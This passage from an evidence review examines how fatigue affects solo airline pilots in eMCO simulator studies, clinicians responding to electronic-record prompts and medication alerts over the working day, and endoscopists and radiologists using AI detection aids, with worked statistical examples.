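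Boredom could make a lone pilot tire sooner. The pilot has nobody to talk to and, over an ocean, little radio traffic. Van Drongelen and colleagues cite evidence that alertness falls most in the monotonous part of the cruise and that bored people have more lapses of attention. But the few studies of boredom relied on people's own ratings, so nobody yet knows how much faster a lone pilot would tire.

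The sleeping pilot would also need time to recover after waking. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 studies and found that impairment lasted from 0 to 35 minutes. As in the NASA nap experiment, how alert people felt did not clearly match how well they performed.

None of those studies tested pilots, as Dorothee Fischer told a workshop (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*). In *Sleep inertia in aviation*, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024) call any extrapolation to pilots' performance "hypothetical".

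### An engine fire four minutes after waking

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested the arrangement with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after about 3.5 hours of sleep. At 6:30, the captain began flying alone, and the first officer settled down to sleep in the reclined cockpit seat.

In two crews, the captain flew alone for the full two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine fire followed three minutes later. The first two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after the captain's solo period ended, when the first officer had been awake for about an hour.

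In their first hour alone, the five captains' average sleepiness, calculated from the published group averages, rose from 4.2 to 7.6 on the nine-point Karolinska scale. Their boredom rose from 3.6 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from being alone, because no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake. The captains had slept very little, and the researchers did not allow them coffee or food during the flight. But a sleeping colleague did make it harder to stay alert. Captains said they moved less and called the cabin or air traffic control less often than they would have liked, because they were afraid of waking the first officer.

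The crews with a newly woken first officer completed the urgent steps in responding to the fire about as fast as the others. On average, they pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. But in one of these three crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs. Three crews are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

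Real awakenings could be much harder than those in the study. The researchers managed to record the sleep of only two of the woken pilots. These two had slept for an average of 38 minutes and woke from the lightest stage of sleep, after the hours when sleep inertia is usually worst. Fischer and colleagues also note that the fire may have helped to wake people up.

One captain said that after the airport closed, he slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up. He later wondered whether eMCO might encourage unsafe decisions. Another thought the exhausted pilot who had been flying alone might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken.

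### A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, looked at decisions and workload instead of sleep. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit as if to rest, but waited elsewhere in the building while the other pilot flew alone. To allow for sleep inertia, the captain was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after being called back.

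| | Normal flight | System failure |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Frankfurt to Buenos Aires | Munich to San Francisco |
| Problem | A passenger falls ill, seems to recover, then becomes critical | One hydraulic system overheats, then a second leaks |
| Lone pilot's mental workload, from 0 to 10 (median) | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Lowest and highest ratings | 1.0 and 8.5 | 0 and 10 |
| Captains who joined in too early | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

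When a passenger fell ill, the lone pilot had to decide when the situation was serious enough to call the captain. Four pilots called early, while the other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. One of those five set off for Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed the airport, and realised his mistake when he explained the plan to the captain. In another crew, the captain had already returned and also proposed Lisbon before the crew chose Rabat. Two pilots can miss the same notice, but discussing the decision gives them another chance to find it.

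The lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty eight times across the 18 flights. The crews later changed four of those choices. Not all four original choices were clear mistakes, since pilots can reasonably disagree about weather and runway length, but four changes out of eight suggest that the second opinion mattered.

In the hydraulic scenario, all nine lone pilots switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. Pilots said that the A350's automation made the situation manageable and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft.

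The captains who joined in too early had not been asleep. A groggy captain might be just as impatient to help, and would be a worse judge of whether to do so. Waiting also has a drawback. One lone pilot kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which took the aircraft further from the airports in Britain.

### Why the study could not show equivalent safety

Zon and Roelen base their argument mainly on what a lone pilot lacks: a colleague's cross-checks, someone to notice drowsiness, and immediate help from an alert pilot.

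As an invented example, suppose a rested pilot fails to catch 10% of their own errors and a tired pilot 20%. If a second tired pilot independently misses 20% of what the first one missed, only 4% of the errors get through, fewer than with one rested pilot. To match this, an automated check would have to catch 80% of the errors that a tired lone pilot missed. Real colleagues' mistakes overlap, as the Lisbon case shows, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's cross-checks in general.

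Drowsiness is hard for a machine to detect in cruise because an alert pilot may also do nothing for long periods. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, a fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. If a flight attendant checked every 15 minutes instead, a pilot who fell asleep at a random moment would go unnoticed for an average of seven and a half minutes, and cargo flights may have no attendants. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a second pilot because it assumes that the second pilot is awake, whereas both pilots were asleep on flight 6723.

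Sleep inertia matters most when there is no time to recover from it. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act effectively. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The lone pilot also cannot leave the controls, although healthy pilots go on average only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks, which is less than the proposed shift.

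These results do not prove that eMCO would cause more accidents. Five crews in one experiment and nine in the other are far too few to estimate a rare risk, and neither experiment included an ordinary two-pilot flight for comparison. Testing more crews might show that the risks are manageable or that they are worse than feared. But the manufacturers are asking to remove an existing safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to show that its replacement works, which they have not done on the evidence in the study.

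### What manufacturers and pilots say

Manufacturers are partly responsible for the gap in the evidence. They told Zon and Roelen that eMCO aircraft would have pilot-monitoring systems, but gave no details of how these would work or what they could detect. The researchers therefore could not assess the systems or give the manufacturers credit for them. Manufacturers may have commercial reasons for secrecy, and they also stand to gain from selling aircraft that need fewer pilots.

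Representatives of the manufacturers Embraer and Dassault attended the 2024 workshop, before the simulator results were available. Embraer's Ney Ricardo Moscati asked whether results from Airbus simulators would apply to other aircraft. Jan-Philipp Buch, one of the researchers, replied that the aircraft type hardly mattered for what they wanted to measure. The A350 pilots' later comments suggest that it affects workload a good deal.

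Juan Carlos Lozano, of the international pilots' federation IFALPA, asked the researchers to consider a crew whose first officer had only the minimum experience. In the A350 experiment, the least experienced lone pilot had 3,200 flying hours and most had at least 7,000. The results may therefore overstate how well a newly qualified first officer would perform alone.

After the study, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argued in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that sensors for detecting incapacitation were unavailable or not reliable enough, and that data from flights with relief crews could not predict a lone pilot's alertness. ALPA, the American pilots' union, took up these objections in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025). The objections are not quite independent support for the European study, because Ries Simons appears to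 be the R. Simons who co-wrote its fatigue review. The union also has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs. The volunteers in the simulators may have shared that interest, so their ratings of fatigue and workload call for some caution, though a recorded choice of a closed airport does not.

Formally, the report gives only the contractors' opinion and does not commit EASA, which commissioned it to inform its work on possible rules for eMCO. The aviation journalist Thierry Dubois nevertheless interpreted it as a "change of heart" at the agency (Dubois, in *Daily Memo*).

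### A tired pilot with an automated second opinion

The study measured very little about reliance on automation. Neither experiment gave a lone pilot wrong automated advice or recorded how often pilots checked their instruments. Niedermeier and Buch observed that the lone pilots followed procedures carefully, often reading checklists aloud. However, the pilots knew they were being filmed, and the aircraft had diagnosed the hydraulic faults correctly. The researchers used the high workload ratings and what pilots told them afterwards to infer that a lone pilot needs dependable automation.

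Several pilots wanted more automation, including a system that would recommend a diversion airport as a second opinion. Such a system might have steered the lone pilot away from Lisbon. But if it had not accounted for the closure and had recommended Lisbon, a tired pilot would have had to catch the error with no colleague to consult. Neither experiment tested whether a tired pilot would catch such an error alone.

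## Clinicians answering prompts and alerts late in the working day

Doctors and nurses receive automated prompts and alerts throughout the day. A prompt in a patient's electronic record recommends something nobody has ordered yet, such as a vaccine. An alert usually warns about something a clinician is ordering, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. The software logs when each message appeared and what happened next, and hospitals have records of millions of responses. But the records seldom show how tired the clinician was, so researchers usually have to use the time of day as a substitute.

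### Flu vaccines from morning to late afternoon

*Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) covers 11 primary care practices at the University of Pennsylvania over three flu seasons. In the first two seasons, doctors had to remember to check whether a patient was due a vaccine, discuss it and order it. In the third, three practices introduced a prompt for the medical assistants, who see patients before the doctor does. The assistant had to accept or cancel a vaccine order for each eligible patient, and the doctor had to review and sign accepted orders. The other eight carried on as before.

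Across all the practices and seasons, doctors ordered the vaccine for about 44% of eligible patients between 8 and 10 a.m. and 38% at noon. The rate rose to 40% at 1 p.m., after lunch, and then fell to 32% at 4 p.m.

The prompt worked well overall. Over a whole season, the vaccination rate rose from about 51% to 59% at the practices that used it and fell from 47% to 46% at the others. After adjustment, Kim and colleagues put the gain at 9.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 14.3). The three practices had chosen to use the prompt, so they may have been keener on vaccination in other ways. The researchers had also picked comparison practices with unusually high vaccination rates, which tend to fall back towards the average. But rates at those practices fell by only about 1.5 points, so this fall can explain little of the gain.

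The rate still fell across the day at the practices with the prompt. Their 4 p.m. rate rose from 33% to 40%, almost matching the old 8 a.m. rate of 41%, but the morning rate rose too. Kim and colleagues report increases of 8 to 14 percentage points depending on the time of day, which implies a new 8 a.m. rate of at least 49%. The gap between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. was therefore at least about nine points with the prompt, compared with eight before it.

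### Which click saves effort?

The afternoon rate did not catch up with the morning rate, as it would have if tired staff had simply gone along with the computer and accepted more prompts late in the day. One reason may be that accepting meant more work. Either answer took one click, but accepting led to a conversation, a signature and an injection, while cancelling required nothing further. An assistant who wanted to save effort would cancel. A system that ordered the vaccine unless somebody cancelled it might produce the opposite pattern.

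Kim and colleagues counted orders, not how often assistants accepted the prompt, so it is also possible that assistants accepted it just as often at 4 p.m. as in the morning. An order required the assistant to accept the prompt, the patient to agree and the doctor to sign. If each of these happens 80% of the time in the morning, about 51% of patients get an order. If each rate drops to 75% by late afternoon, about 42% do. Small drops at each step can therefore produce a fall as large as the real one, and part of that fall could come from patients' decisions.

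Whoever was responsible, staff followed less of the computer's good advice as the day went on, which is closer to disuse than to over-reliance. US guidance recommends offering the vaccine during visits, and the prompt appeared only for patients whose records showed they were eligible. Because so little of the advice was wrong, the study cannot show whether tired staff would have caught bad advice.

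### Cancer screening at the end of a session

*Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) found a similar fall in screening orders at 33 practices in the same health system, but did not study a prompt. Doctors ordered breast screening for 64% of eligible women at 8 a.m. and 48% at 5 p.m. For colorectal screening, the rate fell from 37% to 23%. The gap in breast screening remained a year later, when 33% of the women with 8 a.m. appointments had completed it, compared with 18% of those with 5 p.m. appointments.

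The table shows when in the day orders became less likely in the two studies. It gives the adjusted odds of an order relative to 8 a.m., so 0.50 means the odds were half as high.

| Appointment | Flu vaccine | Breast screening | Colorectal screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 a.m. | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Noon | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 p.m. | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 p.m. | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
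| 4 p.m. | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Orders for breast and colorectal screening fell towards the end of the morning, partly recovered, and fell again at 4 p.m. Colorectal screening rates were about the same at 3 p.m. as at 11 a.m., and breast screening rates were, if anything, higher at 3 p.m. If fatigue simply built up all day, both would have been clearly lower at 3 p.m., as flu vaccination rates were.

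Doctors may tire during each session and recover over lunch, or they may fall behind schedule and use lunch to catch up. Hsiang and colleagues suggest both lateness and the disputed idea of decision fatigue as explanations, but could not separate their effects. They add that patients seen late may want to go home, and that doctors may stop bringing up screening after several patients have refused it. Running late probably reduces screening more than vaccination, because screening takes longer to explain and the patient has to arrange another visit.

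A prompt to medical assistants had an even larger effect on screening than on vaccination. *Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* reports an adjusted gain of 22.2 percentage points in breast screening orders, which reached 87.5% at the practices with the prompt. An average that high limits how far orders could have fallen late in the day, but it doesn't show whether they still fell.

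### Alert fatigue is a different kind of fatigue

Before Kim's study, one practice had tried showing the vaccine prompt to doctors as well as assistants. The doctors complained of alert fatigue, and nobody was sure who should respond, so the designers stopped showing it to doctors. Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after receiving many of them, so a well-rested doctor can have it at nine in the morning, and an exhausted doctor on a ward with few alerts may not.

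In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many messages that they cannot pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to the same message as its novelty wears off. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

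The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient that year. By contrast, acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccines, which many patients have probably had elsewhere by late in the season.

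If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The typical clinician received about three reminders per visit. A fourth would increase the number received by a third but lower the chance of accepting each by 30%, so the clinician would accept about 7% fewer in total (4/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.93).

Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, which they measured as the number of patients and visits per year. This doesn't show that bodily fatigue has no effect, because a doctor who works two very long days a week has a low annual count and may still be exhausted by each evening. The researchers had no data on hours worked, sleep or time pressure.

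Hospital staff often describe alert fatigue without mentioning tiredness. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, they blamed irrelevant messages, time pressure and bad timing. One explained that a reminder to update a patient's resuscitation status is not a priority because it appears when they open the record for another purpose. That timing problem would remain even if staff were well rested.

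Fatigue from long hours and fatigue from repeated alerts are easy to confuse in hospital records, because they can grow together. By late afternoon, a doctor may have worked eight hours and dismissed dozens of alerts. Sending some clinicians fewer alerts while keeping their hours the same would help separate the two.

### Medication alerts around the clock

A children's hospital in Cincinnati has one of the largest data sets on alerts at night. In *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital*, Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017) analysed about 563,000 medication alerts over two years and recorded whether prescribers cancelled or changed the order. Prescribers did so most often around midnight (2 a.m. in the paper's summary) and least often at 7 a.m.

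The response rate was lowest at 7 a.m., which could reflect exhausted staff finishing a night shift or fresh staff starting the day in a hurry. The pattern therefore does not simply show that people ignore more alerts at night because they are tired. Dexheimer and colleagues favour the morning rush as the explanation, when doctors enter many orders during their rounds. Alert overload does not easily explain the results either, since the response rate was highest, at 38%, among people who saw about 49 alerts in a day, though the researchers did not adjust that figure for specialty or type of work.

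*Factors associated with medication warning acceptance for hospitalized adults* (2015) covers 40,391 warnings at a Baltimore hospital. Prescribers accepted only 4% of them. An apparent effect of night work on acceptance disappeared after adjustment.

| Time of the order | Warnings accepted |
|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 2.8% |
| 6 a.m. to noon | 3.0% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 4.6% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 4.3% |

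Prescribers accepted about 40% fewer warnings after midnight than in the afternoon. But the morning rate was almost as low, which counts against night-time fatigue as the main cause. After the researchers adjusted for patient, ward, prescriber, drug and type of warning, time of day was no longer statistically significant, though a small effect could still exist.

Staffing alone can produce a gap like this. At this hospital, residents (doctors in training) accepted 3.1% of warnings and attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) accepted 6.8%. Take a hypothetical staffing pattern in which residents receive 90% of the warnings at night and half of them by day, and attendings receive the rest. The acceptance rate would be 3.5% at night and 5.0% by day, even if nobody's behaviour changed with the hour. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee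 and colleagues (2020) also report a difference by seniority in a Seoul emergency department, where residents overrode 64% of alerts and senior staff 56%. Doctors there also overrode more alerts for patients with less severe conditions.

A much larger study from New York, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026), did find that clinicians were less likely to act on alerts later in the working day. It examined 2.85 million alerts in primary care, about 15% of which led to an action such as placing an order. The chance of action fell by 2.8% with each later working hour, or about 20% over eight hours, for instance from 16% to 13%.

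Viswanadham and colleagues compared responses to the same alert at different hours, so the decline cannot come from different types of alert appearing in the afternoon. But they did not compare each clinician's own responses across the day, so the decline could reflect differences between clinicians who work mostly in the morning and those who work mostly in the afternoon. They allowed for similarities among one clinician's responses when calculating the uncertainty, but this does not remove those differences. They suggest that busy clinics or too many alerts could explain the decline, and they describe the analysis as descriptive, not causal.

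### Was the override a mistake?

None of these time-of-day analyses assessed whether the overrides were appropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, notes that an override can mean that the alert was a duplicate, that it came at a bad moment or that the clinician had a good reason. The record is the same whether a doctor reads a false warning and rejects it or dismisses it without reading it.

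Fatigue could raise the acceptance rate by causing more errors that alerts correctly flag. Suppose software produces 20 false alarms per 1,000 prescriptions and also flags every real error. Rested doctors make two errors per 1,000 prescriptions and tired doctors make four. If both groups correct every real error and override every false alarm, the rested doctors accept 2 of 22 alerts (9%) and the tired doctors accept 4 of 24 (17%). The tired doctors seem more receptive to advice, although both groups judge the alerts equally well.

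It is plausible but not settled that tired doctors make more errors. *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020) used a machine-learning system to look for prescription errors at a large Israeli hospital. According to ISRAEL21c's *Physician burnout, inexperience cause prescription errors*, the system flagged more than 3,700 of 1.65 million prescriptions. Working back-to-back shifts doubled the risk of an error, and a high workload raised it eightfold. These were presumed errors, and MedAware, whose system flagged them, paid for part of the study. An older study, *Investigation of correlation between house-staff work hours and prescribing errors* (2004), found no significant relationship between the number of hours doctors had worked during a 24-hour shift and the frequency or severity of their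 errors.

### Slower responses as a nurse's shift goes on

Research on bedside alarms comes closer to measuring fatigue because it uses hours into the shift instead of the time of day. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summarises a study in which nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to monitor alarms and became slightly slower with each hour of the shift. They responded to alarms that needed action in under a minute on average.

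Nurses may have slowed down because of fatigue, but they also learn during a shift which patients' monitors keep giving false alarms, and it would be sensible to ignore those for longer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether nurses also slowed down for the alarms that mattered. Nurses responded quickly to those alarms on average, which shows that they were good at picking them out, but not whether they still were in the last hours of the shift.

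### Separating fatigue from the time of day

Even the number of alerts at a given hour can mislead, because it depends partly on how much work nurses are doing. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied drug pumps that warn nurses about unusual doses. The evening shift produced 40% of the alerts and the night shift 28%, but evening nurses also started more infusions. Alerts followed 4.2% of infusion starts in the evening and 4.3% at night, so the higher evening count is not evidence that evening nurses programmed the pumps less carefully. Even these rates could be distorted, since one very sick baby could account for most of a month's alerts.

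Patients may also differ by time of day. Kim and colleagues checked whether people who want a flu vaccine tend to book early appointments, and found that people vaccinated the previous year had much the same appointment times as those who were not. That makes it less likely that keener patients explain the decline, but the same person may still be more willing to discuss a vaccine at 8 a.m. than at 4 p.m., when they may be in a hurry to leave.

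Hsiang and colleagues compared each doctor with themselves, which controls for permanent differences between doctors and can change the result considerably. The raw rate of colorectal screening orders rose from 31% at 11 a.m. to 34% at noon, but in the adjusted comparison the odds of an order were lower at noon than at 11. The apparent recovery in the raw rate probably came from which doctors and patients had noon appointments.

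The same method cannot rule out the effect of clinics running late, because a doctor's own 4 p.m. appointments are more likely to run late than their 8 a.m. ones. Researchers would have to record when each visit actually began. If orders fell just as much on days when the clinic ran on time, lateness could not be the main cause.

Staggered starting times would help separate the effect of hours worked from that of the time of day. At 3 p.m., a doctor who started at 8 a.m. has worked seven hours, while one who started at 1 p.m. has worked two. If the first responds to fewer prompts, the time of day cannot explain the difference. Ideally, clinics would assign starting times at random, since doctors who choose late starts may differ from those who choose early ones.

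Researchers would still need to measure fatigue directly, because people do not tire at the same rate. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (2026) followed five intensive care doctors through 38 twelve-hour shifts. On average, four felt more fatigued by the evening and one felt less. The changes during a shift were at most 2.5 points on the study's scale, while the doctors' average evening scores ranged from about 11 to 31. An analysis based only on time of day would treat all five as equally tired in the evening. Giving clinicians a short vigilance test a few times per shift, like the one the airline pilots took, would show who was impaired when a prompt appeared.

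## AI assistance in colonoscopy and image reading late in the day

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor or specially trained nurse) passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The endoscopist does most of the searching while slowly withdrawing the camera. AI software can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. A laboratory examines the tissue that the endoscopist removes, so researchers learn whether it was an adenoma, whereas records of medication alerts rarely show whether the advice was right.

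The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, cite research linking each percentage-point increase in this rate to a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations. They investigated whether AI could stop the rate from falling as endoscopists work through a session.

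### Early and late sessions in Wuhan

Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials with 1,780 patients at a hospital in Wuhan, China. The trials tested a detector, which marks possible polyps on the screen, and a monitor, which tracks how fast the endoscopist withdraws the camera and warns when the camera has slipped past a stretch of bowel, but does not mark polyps. The first trial compared the monitor with no AI. The second compared no AI, each tool alone, and both together.

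An examination counted as late if it ended between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. or between 3 and 5 p.m., so "late" means late in a half-day. The table gives the adenoma detection rates.

| Group | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% (49 of 357) | 5.7% (15 of 263) |
| Monitor only | 19.5% (68 of 349) | 20.0% (55 of 275) |
| Detector only | 25.3% (42 of 166) | 14.7% (15 of 102) |
| Both | 27.8% (47 of 169) | 35.4% (35 of 99) |
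| All AI groups | 23.0% (157 of 684) | 22.1% (105 of 476) |

The rate fell by more than half without AI but barely changed across all the AI groups. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could eliminate the decline.

More than half of the "AI" examinations used only the monitor, which gives no advice about what is or isn't a polyp. Late in the day, the rate fell by 10.6 percentage points with the detector alone, compared with 8.0 points without AI, and rose with both tools. The two late groups with a detector had only about 100 patients each, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

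The steady rate with the monitor suggests that hurry may explain part of the decline. Endoscopists running late before lunch may withdraw the camera too fast, and a speed warning would help them whether or not they are tired. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue but did not measure it.

### Did AI really change the decline?

The decline was statistically significant without AI (*p* = 0.005) but not with it (*p* = 0.78). That contrast does not show that the groups differ, and the same was true of the morning and afternoon groups in AutoCAMS. The direct test is whether AI helped more in late sessions than in early ones.

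After adjustment, AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.60 in early sessions and 3.81 in late ones. Lu and colleagues describe the late effect as larger but report no test of the difference. In a rough test based on their published confidence intervals, the late odds ratio was about 2.4 times the early one (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8, *p* ≈ 0.02), which supports an interaction for the AI groups taken together. For the detector alone, the ratio was 1.8, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.9 (*p* ≈ 0.3), so it is unclear whether marking polyps helped more late in a session.

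Even the combined result depends heavily on the 15 patients in whom unassisted endoscopists found an adenoma late in a session. The unadjusted *p*-value is 0.007. If they had found adenomas in five more patients, it would have been about 0.05.

Pooling the trials also weakened the randomisation. The first trial supplied 56% of the examinations without AI but 31% of those with it. It took place a year before the second and involved a partly different group of endoscopists. Lu and colleagues adjusted for the endoscopists' experience, but other differences between the trials may remain.

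### Later studies disagree

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on the Adenoma Detection Rate throughout the Day* (2023) covers 303 colonoscopies and makes the same inference from one significant and one non-significant result. The detection rate fell over the day without AI (*p* = 0.015) but not with it (*p* = 0.65). The overall rate was 43% without AI and 39% with it. If one rate fell and the other stayed level, unassisted endoscopists probably had a higher detection rate than assisted ones early in the day, so the results offer little support for the software.

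The results of two larger studies also conflict. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), four Danish centres alternated between two weeks with a detector and two weeks without. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared endoscopists' first three procedures of the day at a Montreal hospital with their fourth to seventh.

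| Study | Without AI, early → late | With AI, early → late | Gain from AI, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 13.7% → 5.7% | 23.0% → 22.1% | 9 → 16 points |
| Lagström and colleagues | 46.7% → 46.3% | 57.7% → 61.9% | 11 → 16 points |
| Huang and colleagues | 39.4% → 40.9% | 49.9% → 39.9% | 11 → −1 points |

Detection did not decline in the afternoon in Denmark, so there was no decline for AI to offset. In Montreal, detection declined only with AI, and the benefit of AI was gone by the later procedures. Huang and colleagues suggest alert fatigue, but their abstract does not report how many prompts appeared or whether endoscopists ignored them. Detection could also have fallen because endoscopists left the searching to the software. Chance is another possible explanation, since a rough test from the published intervals gives *p* ≈ 0.06 for the difference between the two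 trends.

Many clinics may have no late-day decline in adenoma detection for AI to prevent. Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) describes an analysis of 76,445 examinations in which morning and afternoon rates were almost identical (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03). Schedules may explain some of the variation, since Lu and colleagues cite studies in which the decline disappeared with three-hour shifts or 45 minutes per patient.

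### How a steady rate can hide more missed lesions

Unlike the sonar experiment, in which nobody worked without the aid while tired, these studies include late examinations without AI, so they can show whether an aid offsets a late-day decline. But an aid that offsets fatigue does not necessarily leave reliance unchanged. Suppose, for example, that patients seen early have 100 adenomas in total, patients seen late have another 100, and the software can flag 80 in each group.

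| Invented case | Found, of the 80 the AI can flag | Found, of the 20 it cannot | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no AI | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Late, no AI | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Early, with AI | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Late, with AI | 76 | 8 | 84 |

With AI, endoscopists find 84 adenomas both early and late in the day, so detection no longer declines. Without AI, they find 60 late in the day. But AI also increases the number of unflagged adenomas they miss late in the day, from 8 of 20 to 12. Early in the day, AI adds only two such misses rather than four, and the difference of two is the effect of fatigue on reliance.

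Most patients in this example are still better off with AI, but how much they benefit depends on which adenomas the endoscopists miss. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 20%, mainly by finding very small growths. A large adenoma that the software fails to flag could matter more than several of these small growths.

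The detection rate would be a poor measure of missed adenomas even if researchers knew what the software had flagged. A patient counts as a success once the endoscopist finds one adenoma, whether or not the endoscopist misses another. To estimate misses, researchers usually have to examine the same patient twice.

The rate also does not show whether tired endoscopists accept more false prompts, but the tissue they remove is a partial measure of this. In the same meta-analysis, AI increased removals of hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, by 39%. In the Danish trial, the share of patients who had only harmless tissue removed was 15.1% with AI and 17.1% without, but the difference was not significant. Neither source breaks these figures down by time of day, although a hospital could do this with its laboratory results and procedure times.

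Eye-tracking gives some reason to worry about lesions that a polyp detector does not flag. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, found that people's eyes travelled less when they used a detector and that they misread normal tissue more often. The study does not show that tiredness increases these effects of the detector.

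### Radiologists at the end of a shift

Radiologists also search images for small abnormalities, and there is better evidence that long hours impair their work. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for bone fractures before and after a day's work. The paper reports that their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that, in eye recordings from some of those images, tired readers took longer to first look at a fracture, whether or not they then reported it.

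The pattern is similar at night. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports that 32 radiologists in advanced training, who read 10,090 body scans, made errors that affected later care in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night-time ones. Patients scanned at night may be sicker, so fatigue may not explain the whole gap. For a closer comparison, Tarek Hanna and colleagues tested the same 12 radiologists after a normal day and after a nine-hour overnight shift. They warned that fatigue can make cases take longer to read (AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance*).

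Tired readers can raise false alarms as well as miss things. The Hospitalist reports that, in data from more than 97,000 screening mammograms, less experienced radiologists recalled more women and raised more false alarms after working more hours that day. An aid that reduced false alarms might help them as much as one that found extra cancers.

### Wrong AI advice, but no measure of tiredness

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with AI six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

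For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, an increase in omission errors. But in the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers did better with AI, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% without it. One possible reason is that each prompt came with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured readers. In an example shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the scores on a healthy woman's images were 10 and 35, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

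Readers also looked at fewer points per second in the cancers that the AI missed, but the drop from 0.47 to 0.44 seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection by itself. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and discounted it because the AI had not marked it. Similarly, some of the rested students in the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment saw readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

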